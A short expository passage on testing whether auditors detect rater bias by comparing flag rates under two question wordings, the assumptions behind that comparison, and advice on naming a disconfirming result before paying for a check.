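All three auditors wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound approvals. An auditor who flags both groups at the same rate has failed, and the developer can see this without deciding which travel reply is better. But she must assume that the two questions are equivalent, and that sound approvals look much the same to the auditor in both groups. The second assumption could be false if the wording also changes how raters explain themselves. An auditor can also pass without noticing a bias that raters show under both wordings.

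Before paying for a check, a developer can write down which result would count against the judgment she hopes to support, and how often she would expect that result if the judgment were wrong. If she can't think of such a result, she should spend the money on a different check.
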